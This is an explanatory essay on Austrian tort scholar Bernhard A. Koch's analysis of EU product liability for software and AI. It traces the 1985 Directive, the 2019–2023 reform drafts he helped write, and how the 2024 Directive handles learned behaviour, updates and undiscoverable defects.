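# Bernhard A. Koch on product liability for AI and the revised EU Product Liability Directive

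## The 1985 Directive and Koch's case for revising it, to 2019

Bernhard A. Koch, born in 1966, is an Austrian scholar of tort law, the part of private law that deals with compensation for harm outside contracts. He has held a chair at the University of Innsbruck since 2003. According to the university's *Bernhard A. Koch* page, he sat from 2018 to 2020 on an expert group that advised the European Commission on liability for new technologies. Since at least 2017 he has written about whether the EU's 1985 product liability law is adequate for software and AI.

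Product liability rules require a manufacturer to pay for damage that its defective goods cause. In the European Union, these rules come from Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), which member states had to adopt into national law. Its successor, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive), covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts will keep applying the 1985 Directive to older products for years.

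The 1985 Directive was written with products in mind that are finished when they leave the factory. Software fits this assumption poorly because it may learn from use, change through updates by its maker or someone else, and fail in ways nobody could have discovered beforehand.

### Liability without fault, and the moment of release

Under ordinary fault liability, a victim has to show that somebody was careless. The 1985 Directive drops this requirement for producers. Article 4 still requires the victim to prove her damage, the defect and the causal link between them, as Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at the Humboldt University in Berlin, explains in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022). A cyclist whose brakes fail need not know what went on in the factory, but she has to show that the brakes were defective and that the defect caused her fall. Under the Directive, she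 can then recover for her injuries and for damage to her other private property above a threshold of 500 euros, but not for the value of the bicycle itself.

Article 6 defines a product as defective when it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, given all the circumstances, including how the producer presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when the producer put it into circulation. The Court of Justice of the EU explained this test in 2015 in *Boston Scientific*, a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The standard is what the public at large may expect, which a court determines from the product's intended purpose, its objective characteristics and properties, and the specific requirements of the users it is meant for.

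Lawyers disagree about how a court should determine what the public may expect. Some look to consumers' expectations, while others compare the cost of a safer design with the harm it would avoid. Wagner considers the wording of Article 6 closer to consumer expectations but open to the comparison of costs. He doubts that expectations alone can decide a case, because most people expect "safety" without ever having thought about how much of it they want or what it would add to the price.

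Article 7 lists six defences, and two of them matter for AI. Under the later-defect defence in Article 7(b), the producer is not liable if he proves that the defect probably did not exist when he put the product into circulation, or probably arose afterwards. Under the development-risk defence in Article 7(e), he is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

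Stolker (1990) wrote in *Objections to the Development Risk Defence* that the defence had a "turbulent history" even before 1985, because the drafters could not agree whether to include it. They left the choice to the member states, which may exclude the defence under Article 15. *The Economic and Legal Bases of the Development Risk Defence*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, names only Finland and Luxembourg as countries that depart from it. Elsewhere it became what Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, calls one of the pillars of product liability law.

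The case for the defence is mainly about insurance. An economic study for the European Commission concluded that the defence probably helps keep insurance costs stable and litigation at a reasonable level, and that without it high-tech companies would find it very hard to get insurance on reasonable terms. The study also describes development risks as events of very low probability and huge impact. This explains why insurers are reluctant to cover them, but it is an equally good argument against the defence, which leaves the people injured by the product to bear the whole impact.

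What counts as "knowledge" determines how hard the defence is to use. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) the Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts, whatever the practice in the producer's industry, so long as it was accessible at the time. A commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, suggested before mid-2019 that access might no longer be the main difficulty, because so much information was available that producers struggled to find what was valid. AI tools for searching the literature could help with that. If so, better search tools would gradually narrow the defence, because fewer defects would count as undiscoverable.

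In a 2018 article on the development-risk defence, Koch found that the defence's requirements were not entirely clear from the Directive's wording. He does not discuss the defence in his 2019 article on self-driving cars.

The definition of defect and both of these defences depend on the date when the producer puts the product into circulation. The Court of Justice held in *O'Byrne* (2006) that this is when the product leaves the manufacturing process and enters the chain of distribution. That date made sense for the goods of 1985. Once a lawnmower is in the shop, its manufacturer can do little about it, and it would be odd to hold him liable for what others do to it later. The whole scheme depends on this loss of control, so the Directive contains no duty to monitor a product after sale.

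### Software as a product

Koch (2019), in *Product liability for autonomous vehicles*, applied the 1985 Directive's liability scheme to self-driving cars. The article originated in a talk he gave in Gdańsk in October 2019 and builds on his chapter "Product Liability 2.0 – Mere Update or New Version?" in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, a volume of conference papers edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019). He concluded that the Directive was "in urgent need of revision", though the revision he wanted was more modest than that phrase suggests. Above all, he wanted the law to make clear whether software is a product.

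Whether software counts as a product makes no difference to most victims of a car accident, because the car maker is liable for a defective car whether the flaw is in the steering column or in the code. It matters when the car maker is insolvent, or when the victim has some other reason to claim against the developer. Koch expected such claims to arise mainly between companies, when a car maker has paid the victim and wants its money back, and the outcome will then usually depend on the supply contracts.

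Whether software is a product also matters when flawed pre-installed software ruins a car's own hardware. The owner cannot recover this loss from the car maker under the Directive, because it is damage to the product itself. Koch points out that she may be able to recover it from the software developer, since the developer's product is the software and the car is other property. That claim requires software to count as a product. Lost data raise a similar doubt, because it is not obvious that data are "items of property".

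Article 2 defines products as movables, including electricity. Wagner shows that this definition does little to settle whether other intangible goods are covered. The German text uses the term for a movable *thing*, which the German Civil Code limits to physical objects, whereas the English "movable" can be read more broadly. The mention of electricity supports an analogy to other intangible goods, but it is equally consistent with the drafters wanting to include no intangible good except electricity.

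Koch thought that developers of software and producers of other digital content, such as maps, already counted as producers under the Directive, but he did not want anyone to have to rely on that interpretation. He wrote that being left in the dark on this point was "unbearable" in a digital single market, and that if lawmakers decided against including digital products, they would have to devise another liability regime for them. His caution proved justified in 2021, when the Court of Justice held in *Krone* that the Directive does not cover wrong advice in a newspaper article. Wagner thinks the judgment made it harder to argue for including software by interpretation alone.

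### When a learning machine is defective

On defect, Koch observes that people who buy a computer or a phone know about patch days and constant updates, and presumably no longer expect the device to work flawlessly. He leaves it to the Court of Justice to decide whether this lowers the safety they are entitled to expect. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the word "entitled" makes the test about what people may demand, and someone who is used to her phone crashing can still demand that her car's brakes work.

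Koch thought the courts' existing formulas, including the one from *Boston Scientific*, would probably be adequate for ordinary software. He had doubts about applying them to products that are meant to develop their own way of making decisions. He wrote of such a system that "it is predictable that it will be unpredictable", and cited a paper on AI governance in which Google concedes that it is hard to foresee all of a system's behaviour.

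The difficulty is partly that a self-driving car has to choose what to do before the accident, from the data it has and the algorithms its makers gave it, while a judge determines afterwards what the right choice would have been. If a car brakes hard for a cardboard box and the car behind runs into it, the judge knows by then that the box was empty. If the public were entitled to a car that always makes the right decision, as judged later, every such mistake would be a defect, and the producer would in effect guarantee the outcome of every journey.

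Koch did not go that far. He assumed everyone could agree that, at a minimum, an autonomous vehicle should behave in a way that prevents accidents "to the extent technically feasible". Passengers may expect this, and so may pedestrians and people in other vehicles, who never chose the product.

Koch's formula is rather demanding as a minimum. "Technically feasible" sets no limit on cost, while on Wagner's approach a court would ask whether a safer design was worth its price. A sensor that prevents one more accident in a billion kilometres is technically feasible even if it doubles the price of the car. The formula also leaves open the hardest case, in which a driving system is as safe overall as anyone can make it but still does something that no sensible driver would do. It can support finding the car defective because of that one decision, or not defective because of its overall record.

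The fixed date of release is also hard to apply to products that learn. If a car learns a dangerous behaviour on the road, its producer can invoke the later-defect defence, arguing that the behaviour did not exist when the car left the factory. The victim can reply that the capacity to learn such behaviour was there from the start. The 1985 text does not settle the question. Koch's remark about predictable unpredictability would help the victim here. It would also help her against the development-risk defence, because a producer who knew that the system would do unforeseeable things can hardly claim that the danger as such was undiscoverable, even if the particular mistake was. Koch does not draw either conclusion in the article.

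### Updates that bypass the car maker

With an ordinary car, what happens on the road depends mostly on the driver and on features the manufacturer built in. A self-driving car also depends on a constant supply of data from satellites, road infrastructure and probably other cars. Its keeper (the person who controls the vehicle and benefits from it) may have to subscribe to online services run by the car maker or another company. The firms that supplied the original components may also send updates straight to the car, without the car maker's involvement.

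For example, if a car's navigation map was wrong when the car was sold, the car maker is liable for it as for any other defective component. But if the map was right and the map company later sends a faulty update directly to the car, then according to Koch the later-defect defence frees the car maker, and the victim can only pursue the map company. Whether she can sue it under the Directive depends on whether a digital map counts as a product and whether a stream of updates counts as a service, both of which were uncertain.

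She also has to know whether the fault was in the vehicle at release, came with an update or lay in outside data. This may be unclear after a collision, even when something in the car clearly went wrong. The car maker must prove that a defect arose after release, but it only has to show that this is probable, which is not so difficult when several companies have been changing the software since.

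Wagner thought that courts could already read Article 6 to mean that features altered by the car maker's own updates are judged by the date of the update. This reading does not cover updates from third parties. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, notes that the 2024 Directive later loosened the focus on the moment of release to take account of manufacturers' continued control.

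Koch opposed the obvious remedy of reversing the burden of proof, which would require the producer to show that the product was not defective. He called it "nothing less than reallocating the overall risk in disguise". His concern was accidents that nobody can explain, where the victim bears the loss under the ordinary rule and the producer would bear it under a reversed one. If such cases are common, as they will be with networked cars, the producer ends up paying for the risks of traffic rather than for defects, and lawmakers who want that should argue for it openly.

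Koch added that self-driving cars would very likely carry event recorders, or black boxes, which may give the keeper better evidence than she has today. A page later he conceded that the producer remains best placed to interpret the logs, which weakens his argument because a record that only the defendant can read is of limited use to a victim. The concession suggests that the victim needs some help with evidence, though it does not refute his objection to a full reversal.

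### The keeper's insurer or the manufacturer

Koch preferred to keep the victims of traffic accidents out of this argument. Many European countries, though not all, make the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable for accidents, and EU law requires liability insurance for motor vehicles. Koch would keep this system for self-driving cars. The keeper's insurer pays the victim, who does not have to find out whether the cause was a bad sensor, a late update or something else. If the insurer believes the car was defective, it then seeks recourse from the producer, or in practice from the producer's insurer. Koch expected the insurers to settle many such claims in bulk. The Expert Group, which included Koch, envisaged the same route in its 2019 report.

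Koch reached this result by going through the usual reasons for making one person pay rather than another, and finding that some favour holding the producer liable and others the keeper. The producer should be in control of defects, but in the traditional theory he gives up control on release, and the keeper has the vehicle at the time of the accident. The producer understands the technology better, while the keeper benefits from the journey. Producers can normally insure against defects and spread the cost through prices, but this argument is weaker for cars because motor insurance already spreads the loss. Product liability addresses the risks of production, while a collision is primarily a risk of traffic.

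Wagner, by contrast, considered the user's loss of control decisive. He argued that the "driver" of an autonomous car has become a passenger, and nobody would make bus passengers pay for the bus's accidents. Only the manufacturer can make the driving system safe and keep improving it, so liability should give the manufacturer an incentive to do so. Strict liability for users does not serve this purpose, because they cannot prevent the harm by taking more care. It might lead them to drive less, but the manufacturer can achieve that too by charging according to use.

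*Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a 2021 abstract by Wagner, reports that much of the economic literature favours moving accident costs from drivers, keepers and their insurers to car makers, who would pass them on as something like a fee per mile. This partly answers Koch's point about benefit, since those who travel more would pay more.

The economists, however, assume a different kind of liability from that in the 1985 Directive. Steven Shavell, whose work Wagner discusses there, assumes that the manufacturer pays without any proof of a defect. Shavell found a flaw in that rule. When two self-driving cars collide and each side owes the other the same amount, the payments cancel out, and the incentives are the same as if nobody were liable. He proposed that damages go to the state instead, which Wagner considers too outlandish to appeal to lawmakers. Under the 1985 Directive,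 the manufacturer has an incentive only to the extent that claimants can prove a defect, which Koch thinks will be difficult.

Wagner and Koch are closer on current law than their emphases suggest. Wagner accepts that keepers remain strictly liable where national law says so, and mentions that Germany confirmed this for autonomous cars in 2021. He opposes new or stricter liability for users. Koch leaves the producer ultimately liable for defective cars. They differ over who should bear the cost of accidents in which no one can prove a defect. Under Koch's approach, keepers continue to bear it through their insurance premiums. Lohsse and colleagues defend such a result because many risks of AI depend on how and how much people use it and can hardly be traced to a defect, and because the operator both creates the added risk and profits from it.

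Koch's route is clearly better for an injured pedestrian, who gets her money without a technical inquiry. Whether it is also better for safety incentives depends on what happens afterwards between the insurers. The problem of proof remains, but the motor insurer is better placed to deal with it because it has more money, more expertise and many similar accidents to compare. But if the motor insurers recover little, or settle in bulk at a flat rate, a manufacturer with a dangerous driving system will hardly notice the difference, and Wagner's objection stands.

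Keeper liability also has limits, which are easy to miss when the example is a car accident. A keeper who is hurt in her own car cannot claim against herself, so she still needs product liability. Outside traffic, there is often no strictly liable keeper and no compulsory insurer to pay first. Koch also noted that the balance may shift if manufacturers run their own fleets instead of selling cars. The keeper and the producer would then be the same company, so it would matter much less to an outsider injured by one of its cars which of the two theories a court applied.

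Some people wanted to make the car itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status for robots, which writers on the subject call the "ePerson". Koch dismissed the idea as "artificial and not intelligent" because the car would need funds or insurance to pay anyone, and somebody would have to provide them. Wagner agrees, arguing that the money would have to come from manufacturers and operators, and that victims would bear any damage above the machine's capital or insurance cover.

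Wagner (2018), in *Robot Liability*, saw one use for an ePerson. If hardware and software came to be sold separately on a large scale, victims would need a single party to claim from, and the robot's insurer could pay them and then pursue whichever company was responsible. He thought this had not yet happened and that lawmakers should concentrate on product liability until it did. Koch's car already partly fits this description, since it receives updates from suppliers the car maker does not control. But the keeper's insurer can pay victims and pursue the responsible company without the car becoming a legal person.

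## The reform drafts Koch helped to write, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, Koch helped to write four texts on reforming the 1985 Directive. They go further than his own 2019 article in several places and occasionally differ from it in other ways.

The earliest draft came from the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Koch's *Curriculum vitae* at the University of Innsbruck lists him as a member of the group's New Technologies Formation, a panel made up mostly of academics. The panel signed its report collectively, so nobody can credit a particular passage to him.

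### Updates, logs and connected devices

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended that producers be liable for defective digital products and components just as for physical ones. It reasoned that digital content now does many of the jobs that physical goods did in 1985.

The group also wanted the date of release to stop being a strict cut-off for liability. A producer that still supplies updates or digital services, or has someone supply them on its behalf, would be liable for defects they introduce. It would also be liable if it failed to provide an update it had a duty to provide and the product became unsafe without it. Under this proposal, the car maker in Koch's example of the faulty map update would be liable if it had agreed to the update.

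The group's formal finding on undiscoverable defects is that a development-risk defence "should not apply" to emerging digital technologies. The explanation in the report is narrower: producers should lose the defence where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. Both versions would deny the defence to the maker of a self-learning car, a conclusion Koch had not drawn when he called it predictable that a learning system would be unpredictable. Only the narrower version would let the maker of, for example, a connected kettle with ordinary software keep the defence for a flaw that no test could have found.

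The group's recommendation on proof is harder to reconcile with Koch's opposition to reversing the burden. The producer would have to prove that the product was not defective if the victim would face disproportionate difficulty or cost in proving what level of safety was required or that the product fell short of it. Unexplained accidents with networked cars, the cases that worried Koch, would often meet this condition, so the tension remains even if he objected only to a general reversal.

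The group also proposed requiring producers to build logging into a product if the logs are typically essential for finding out whether one of its risks has materialised, and if logging is proportionate to its cost and its effect on other people's rights. The requirement would cover self-driving cars, since accidents are frequent and severe and the equipment adds little to the price. It would not cover a talking doll with AI, because the log would have to include a child's conversations.

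If the logs are missing, or the defendant refuses access to them, the court would presume that they would have proved the victim's point, and the defendant could try to rebut this. In the group's example, two self-driving cars normally exchange data to settle which enters a lane first. They collide, and the owner of one withholds its log. The court then presumes that her car signalled the other to go first and went ahead anyway.

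Sometimes a victim knows that a system of connected devices failed but not which part was at fault. For such cases, the group proposed the idea of a "commercial and technological unit". Suppose a householder has an alarm made by A in a smart-home system made by B, which C installed and which runs on D's platform. The system fails to alert the police to a burglary. If A, B and D have contracts about how their parts work together, and the householder can rule out C and any outside cause, she can sue all three together for the whole loss. Her internet provider would normally stay outside the unit, because the equipment works with any connection. The group feared that companies would otherwise split their systems into nominally independent parts to obscure who was responsible.

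The Expert Group also moved away from the keeper liability that Koch preferred. It replaced the keeper with the "operator", who controls the risk and benefits from the technology. The operator may be the car's owner or a company that keeps defining the car's features through updates and cloud services, and whichever has more control would be strictly liable. For highly automated cars, the group suggested that lawmakers could treat the company running the system as the operator. That company would buy the insurance and pass on the premiums in its fees. This is closer to Wagner's view than to Koch's.

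### The consultation response of January 2022

In autumn 2021 the Commission opened a public consultation on liability rules for the digital age and AI. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit body in Vienna that drafts proposals for European law, replied through a small working group that Koch led. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022) argued in *ELI Response to the Public Consultation on Civil Liability* that a victim should not have to prove whether a flaw was in the product from the start or was introduced by an update.

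They therefore rewrote the later-defect defence. As long as the original manufacturer supplies the updates, it should escape liability only by showing that the defect probably did not exist at release or at the time of the latest update. The proposed wording keeps the old standard of probability and also covers updates from an "affiliated provider".

Suppose a company sells a robotic lawnmower in March and updates it every month. The July update disables the sensor that stops the blades, and in August the mower injures a child. Under the 1985 Directive, the company can defend itself by showing that the sensor probably worked in March. Under the redraft this is not enough, because the defect existed at the July update. The redraft deals much less well with learning, because if the mower itself learned in August to ignore the sensor, the company can still argue that the defect arose after the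 last update.

The working group was less decided about software from independent companies. If a smartwatch cannot perform its main functions without another firm's app, the victim should be able to sue only the watch maker, which would then recover the money from the app's developer. For later updates by an independent firm, the group described two options. The law could let the manufacturer argue in its defence that the update caused the defect, or it could bar that defence against the victim and leave the two companies to settle the matter between themselves.

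Koch and colleagues suggested that the regular supply of data to a product, such as maps for satellite navigation, should stay outside the Directive, although in 2019 Koch had thought that it already covered producers of digital maps. The group reasoned that companies typically supply such data under a contract, which gives another basis for a claim. A contract claim may help the driver but will seldom help an injured pedestrian. The manufacturer could also use a new defence against the pedestrian's claim, by proving that outside data caused the accident and that nobody could reasonably expect the product to filter out or overcome the error.

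The group doubted whether the development-risk defence should survive "at all". If it did, they wanted the relevant date to take account of updates, as in the later-defect defence, and the law to specify what "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" means now that the internet has made so much more information available than in the late 1970s. They offered no wording for this. Their position was milder than that of the Expert Group, which had wanted to deny the defence to producers of emerging digital technologies.

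On proof, the response is closer to Koch's own article. The group warned that shifting the burden of proving causation often amounts to "determining the outcome of the case", because disproving causation is about as hard for the producer as proving it is for the victim. They also asked why someone injured by a self-driving car should have an easier claim than someone injured by an ordinary one. They thought the defendant's much greater insight into the facts might justify shifting the burden, but wanted to limit this to technologies with distinct features.

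A less drastic measure would be to require the defendant to produce the log files and similar data it controls. If it did not, the court would presume that the data would have supported the victim's case. A duty to keep logs would make this more effective, though the group noted that whether this is feasible depends on the technology. With mass-produced goods, even the producer's record of earlier claims could help a victim find a pattern of defects. Unlike under a full reversal of the burden of proof, the victim would still lose if the accident remained unexplained after the producer had disclosed everything, as she would under the rule Koch had defended in 2019.

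### Learning and updates in the ELI Draft

Christiane Wendehorst, a member of the working group, had meanwhile written a tentative text for an entire new directive. The group developed it from spring 2022, with Wendehorst as chair and Koch and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti as reporters. In July, the Council of the European Law Institute (ELI) approved the result, the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022). The drafters described it as "very tentative" and as a toolbox for lawmakers. They had worked under considerable time pressure, and the draft shows signs of haste in places. For example, a sentence about component makers is repeated in the middle of the article on proof.

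The Draft provides the clarity about software that Koch had called for by treating digital content and digital services as products. These include AI and probably also the map data that the January response would have left out. Under Article 8, the victim can sue the producer of a defective digital element as well as the producer of the finished product. She then has to prove that the flaw in the software caused the defect in the finished product, and that this defect caused her harm.

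Article 7 keeps the 1985 test, based on the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and adds to it. A product is also defective if it is less safe than its design provides for, even if the design was safer than necessary. It must remain safe throughout its expected lifespan. A breach of safety law makes it defective, but compliance does not protect the producer. The court must also consider how well the product resists interference by malicious third parties, how it interacts with other products, and its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".

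In their comment on learning, the drafters wrote that a product "must be considered defective" if its design made it possible for the product to acquire dangerous properties later. If a car learned a dangerous behaviour on the road, this would settle the case in the victim's favour, because the capacity to learn that behaviour would itself be the defect.

Taken literally, the comment is extremely strict, because almost any system that keeps learning could acquire some dangerous property, and its producer would come close to guaranteeing that it never does. Koch's formula, under which a car should prevent accidents as far as technically feasible, was less strict. The article only requires the court to take learning into account, and the same comment treats limits on how a product can change as relevant. A court could therefore read the comment more moderately, to mean that a learning system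 is defective if its design does not adequately limit what it can learn.

For updates, Article 10 requires the producer to prove that the defect did not exist at release, did not originate in any authorised update, and did not result from failing to provide an update that safety law required. It also drops the word "probable", which would make the defence harder to use. The drafters may not have intended this, since they described the reference to updates as the only necessary change.

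An update is "authorised" if the producer of the finished product or the producer of the digital element provides it or consents to it. On this wording, a car maker would be responsible for an update that its software supplier sends straight to the car, even if the car maker knew nothing about it. In Koch's article, such an update freed the car maker from liability. If an outsider provides an update without either producer's consent, the European Law Institute would treat the update as a separate product and the outsider as its producer.

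Article 9 leaves the burden of proof with the victim but requires member states to ensure that it is not too onerous. They may choose how, for example by lowering the standard of proof or granting a right to information. The burden shifts to the defendant in two situations. One is a breach of mandatory safety rules, if the risk those rules address may have materialised. The other concerns logs, but only those the law requires the product to record to detect risks. If a producer withholds logs it kept voluntarily, the burden would not shift automatically, though national law would have to take the victim's lack of access into account. This is narrower than the presumption in the January response.

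Article 10 also keeps the development-risk defence, despite the team's doubts. The defence now depends on the knowledge available when the producer released the product or its last authorised update. The drafters repeated that the law should specify what counts as available knowledge, including information in foreign languages, but they did not specify this in the article.

The new date is awkward because a producer that stops updating its product also fixes the state of knowledge by which a court will judge it. If researchers discover a danger a year after the last update and the producer does nothing about it, the defence still applies, because nobody could have discovered the defect at the time of that update.

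### Liability for breaking safety law

Chapter III of the Draft would deal with that producer. EU safety law requires producers to monitor their products after sale and to act if a danger emerges, for instance by updating or recalling the product. Victims of a breach have to rely on national law, which varies by country. Articles 11 and 12 would give them a uniform claim, including against distributors and online marketplaces.

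The victim would have to prove that a defect caused her damage, that a specific purpose of the duty was to prevent such damage, and that the breach increased the risk of that damage. The company would have to prove that it complied with the duty. If it could not, it would be liable unless it showed that the damage would have happened anyway or that an obstacle beyond its control prevented it from complying. The drafters considered this close to fault liability.

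They gave the example of a distributor that goes on selling an e-scooter after its producer has recalled it for a faulty speed control. A customer who buys one after the recall and is hurt in a crash caused by the fault can sue the distributor. If the battery catches fire instead, the customer cannot sue the distributor, because ignoring the recall did not increase the risk of fire.

The chapter also covers purely financial losses, such as the theft of virtual currency through a security gap, if the duty was clearly meant to prevent them. The drafters wanted the chapter to apply to breaches of the AI Act, then still a proposal, which had been criticized for containing no liability rules. The chapter would help less with the difficulty of proof that Koch had stressed in 2019, since the victim still has to establish a defect, though with the same help as under Article 9.

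### The Commission's proposal and the ELI's objections

The Commission published its proposal for a new product liability directive on 28 September 2022. Much of it resembles the ELI texts. The proposal expressly includes software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after deployment. It also denies manufacturers the later-defect defence for defects caused by software, updates, missing safety updates or related services (digital services that a product needs for one of its functions), if these are within the manufacturer's control. The Expert Group had recommended several of these changes in 2019, so the Commission did not necessarily take them from the ELI.

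Koch and Borghetti were again the reporters for the European Law Institute's reply, *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023). The team welcomed the proposal as a solid foundation and called its definition of defect "a step forward". It still questioned the need for a development-risk defence in its current form, but acknowledged that abolishing the defence might not be politically feasible, so it concentrated on the wording.

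The Commission had inserted the word "objective" before "state of scientific and technical knowledge", which the ELI team considered a very nominal improvement. In the 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, had contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one that an academic in Manchuria publishes in a local Chinese journal. The team pointed out that the Chinese paper would now be online, with automatic translation, so manufacturers find it much harder to keep track of all accessible knowledge. It argued that the law should specify what they have to show.

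The team also objected that the proposal listed the time of release and the period of the manufacturer's control as alternatives, as if a court could choose between them. The team found it inexplicable that member states would lose their option to exclude the defence. Finland, France, Luxembourg and Spain would have had to introduce the defence or extend it to all products, contrary to their earlier choices.

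The Commission went further than the ELI Draft on proof. Courts could order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant had made a plausible case, and would presume a defect if the defendant did not comply. The team approved, but wanted disclosure to be available before a lawsuit as well, since a victim may need the evidence to decide whom to sue. It was less happy with a further presumption for claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity. The proposal did not make clear whether this meant difficulties for the particular claimant or for anyone. It also required the claimant to show only that a defect was "likely", which suggests a probability of 51 per cent, but on the basis of "sufficiently relevant evidence", which in most countries would mean a higher probability.

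The team also objected that the proposal excluded damage that a defective component causes to the product containing it. This would rule out the claim Koch had discussed in 2019, by a car owner against the software developer. The European Law Institute pointed out the odd result that an owner whose car was damaged by defective tyres could claim against the tyre manufacturer if she had bought the tyres separately, but not if they came with the car.

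The team also asked for the directive to expressly cover software that customers use by subscription over the internet, because the form of sale makes no difference to safety. It wanted the directive to deal with refurbished goods and to set minimum rules for claims between companies after one of them has paid the victim. The team opposed the time limit that would extinguish a victim's rights after ten years, or 15 for latent injuries. The ELI Draft had no such limit for death or personal injury, and for other losses it started the ten-year period at the last authorised update.

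Instead of including a chapter on breaches of safety law, the Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. The ELI team asked why victims of AI should have their own, extremely complex set of rules while victims of equally opaque technologies had none, and recommended putting one set of rules for all products into the new directive. Its example was a credit-scoring system that rejects unusually many creditworthy customers, partly because bank staff do not understand its limitations and fail to intervene. If the producer learns of this and does not correct it, a rejected customer who can prove causation could claim her financial loss under the ELI's chapter. She could not have claimed it under the Commission's product liability proposal, which covered only losses from personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data.

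## How the 2024 Directive settled learning, updates and undiscoverable defects

The final text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) differs from the Commission's proposal on several points that the ELI team had criticised. For example, member states regained some of their freedom to exclude the development-risk defence. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which left products released that day under neither the old law nor the new one until the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it.

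Much of the detail on learning and updates is in the recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles (Council of the European Union, 2024). Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create liability that has no basis in the articles.

### Behaviour learned after sale

Article 7 keeps the 1985 test, the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and adds the safety that EU or national law requires. Under Article 7(2)(c), a court must also consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. Learning is only one of the relevant circumstances, and a manufacturer could even cite it in its own favour by arguing that people who buy a learning product accept some unexpected behaviour.

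Recital 32 makes this argument hard to defend. Under it, people may legitimately expect a design that prevents hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Taken literally, this would make the manufacturer liable without a defect, even for harm that no better design could have prevented. Article 7 does not extend liability that far. The recital makes more sense as a narrower rule that a manufacturer cannot escape liability merely because the product learned the dangerous behaviour on its own.

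A victim can use this rule to argue that the design was defective from the start. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), whose main authors are Koch, Piotr Machnikowski and Christiane Wendehorst, supports this argument. If a product became dangerous because its manufacturer designed it to learn, that ability "could be considered a defect", and the later-defect defence fails because the defect existed at release. The comment in the ELI Draft of 2022 was stronger, stating that such a product "must be considered defective".

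Alternatively, the victim can accept that the product was safe at release and argue that it became defective while the manufacturer still controlled it. Article 11(2) removes the defence that the defect arose after release if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and Recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms.

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has this control if it supplies components or updates, or modifies the product, or if it authorises or consents to somebody else doing so. It also has control if it is merely able to supply updates, itself or through another company. The Commission's 2022 definition, available in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, did not include this last possibility. The addition matters because the manufacturer of a connected product can usually update it, even if it never does.

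The ELI paper treats design and control as almost the same thing. It assumes that when AI becomes defective through further learning, its design is typically the cause, so the change happens under the manufacturer's control. This assumption causes no problems for most connected products, but it fails when a user retrains a product without the manufacturer's involvement.

Suppose a man buys a household robot with a training function, never connects it to the internet, and trains it to carry pans across his kitchen. He rewards speed, and the robot eventually scalds a visitor. The manufacturer cannot update the robot and had no part in the retraining, so it has control only if it consented to the change. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible. The same probably applies to retraining, although a function that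 the manufacturer advertises and explains in the manual looks more like consent. Without consent, the manufacturer can use the later-defect defence.

The visitor can still argue that the robot was defective when it left the factory because its user could train it to stop being cautious. The court would have to consider foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, and a warning in the manual would not make a defective robot safe. She wins if the public is entitled to expect a speed limit that no training can remove, but she probably loses if the robot had such a limit and the man went to great lengths to get round it.

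The man himself does not become liable as a manufacturer. Under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer only if, in the course of a commercial activity, he then supplies it to others or puts it into service. A restaurant that retrained the same robot for its own kitchen might well meet this condition, since Recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as new.

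### Updates, and updates that never come

The 1985 Directive's focus on the day of release made sense as long as manufacturers lost control of their products on that day. They can now change safety features over wireless networks, so in Wagner's view the concept of defect has to take this continuing control into account. Article 7(2)(e) therefore provides that if the manufacturer kept control after release, the court looks to the moment when that control ended.

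If a car maker can still update a car on the day of an accident, the car has not yet left the maker's control, and the article gives no other date for assessing whether it was defective. The day of the accident seems the sensible choice, because any earlier date would ignore control the maker still had. A ten-year-old car still need not be as safe as a new one, since under Article 7(3) a product is not defective solely because a better product or an update has since become available.

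Article 11(1)(c) keeps the later-defect defence, and the manufacturer still has to show only that the defect probably arose later. Nothing has changed for a lawnmower whose blade rusts through. But Article 11(2) rules out the defence for defects due to software, updates, related services, substantial modifications or a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety, if the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Recital 17 gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service. Koch's 2019 case of the map company that sends a faulty update straight to the car should therefore be decided the other way, provided that the car maker consented to the supply.

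Liability for a missing update is the boldest of these exceptions, because it makes the manufacturer liable for doing nothing. Under Recital 51, however, the Directive does not impose any obligation to provide updates, so an owner cannot use it to demand one. The law firm Freshfields thinks Article 11(2) might effectively create such an obligation anyway. That seems right for dangers serious enough to injure people, since a manufacturer that can send an update but does not may have to compensate everyone who is hurt. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, does impose a duty to supply security updates, and the European Law Institute links the exception to that Act.

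A manufacturer that supplies an update is not responsible for the owner's failure to install it. This only restores the manufacturer's defence that the defect arose later, which is of no use if the flaw was in the product from the beginning. If the owner is also the victim, a court may reduce her compensation because of her negligence.

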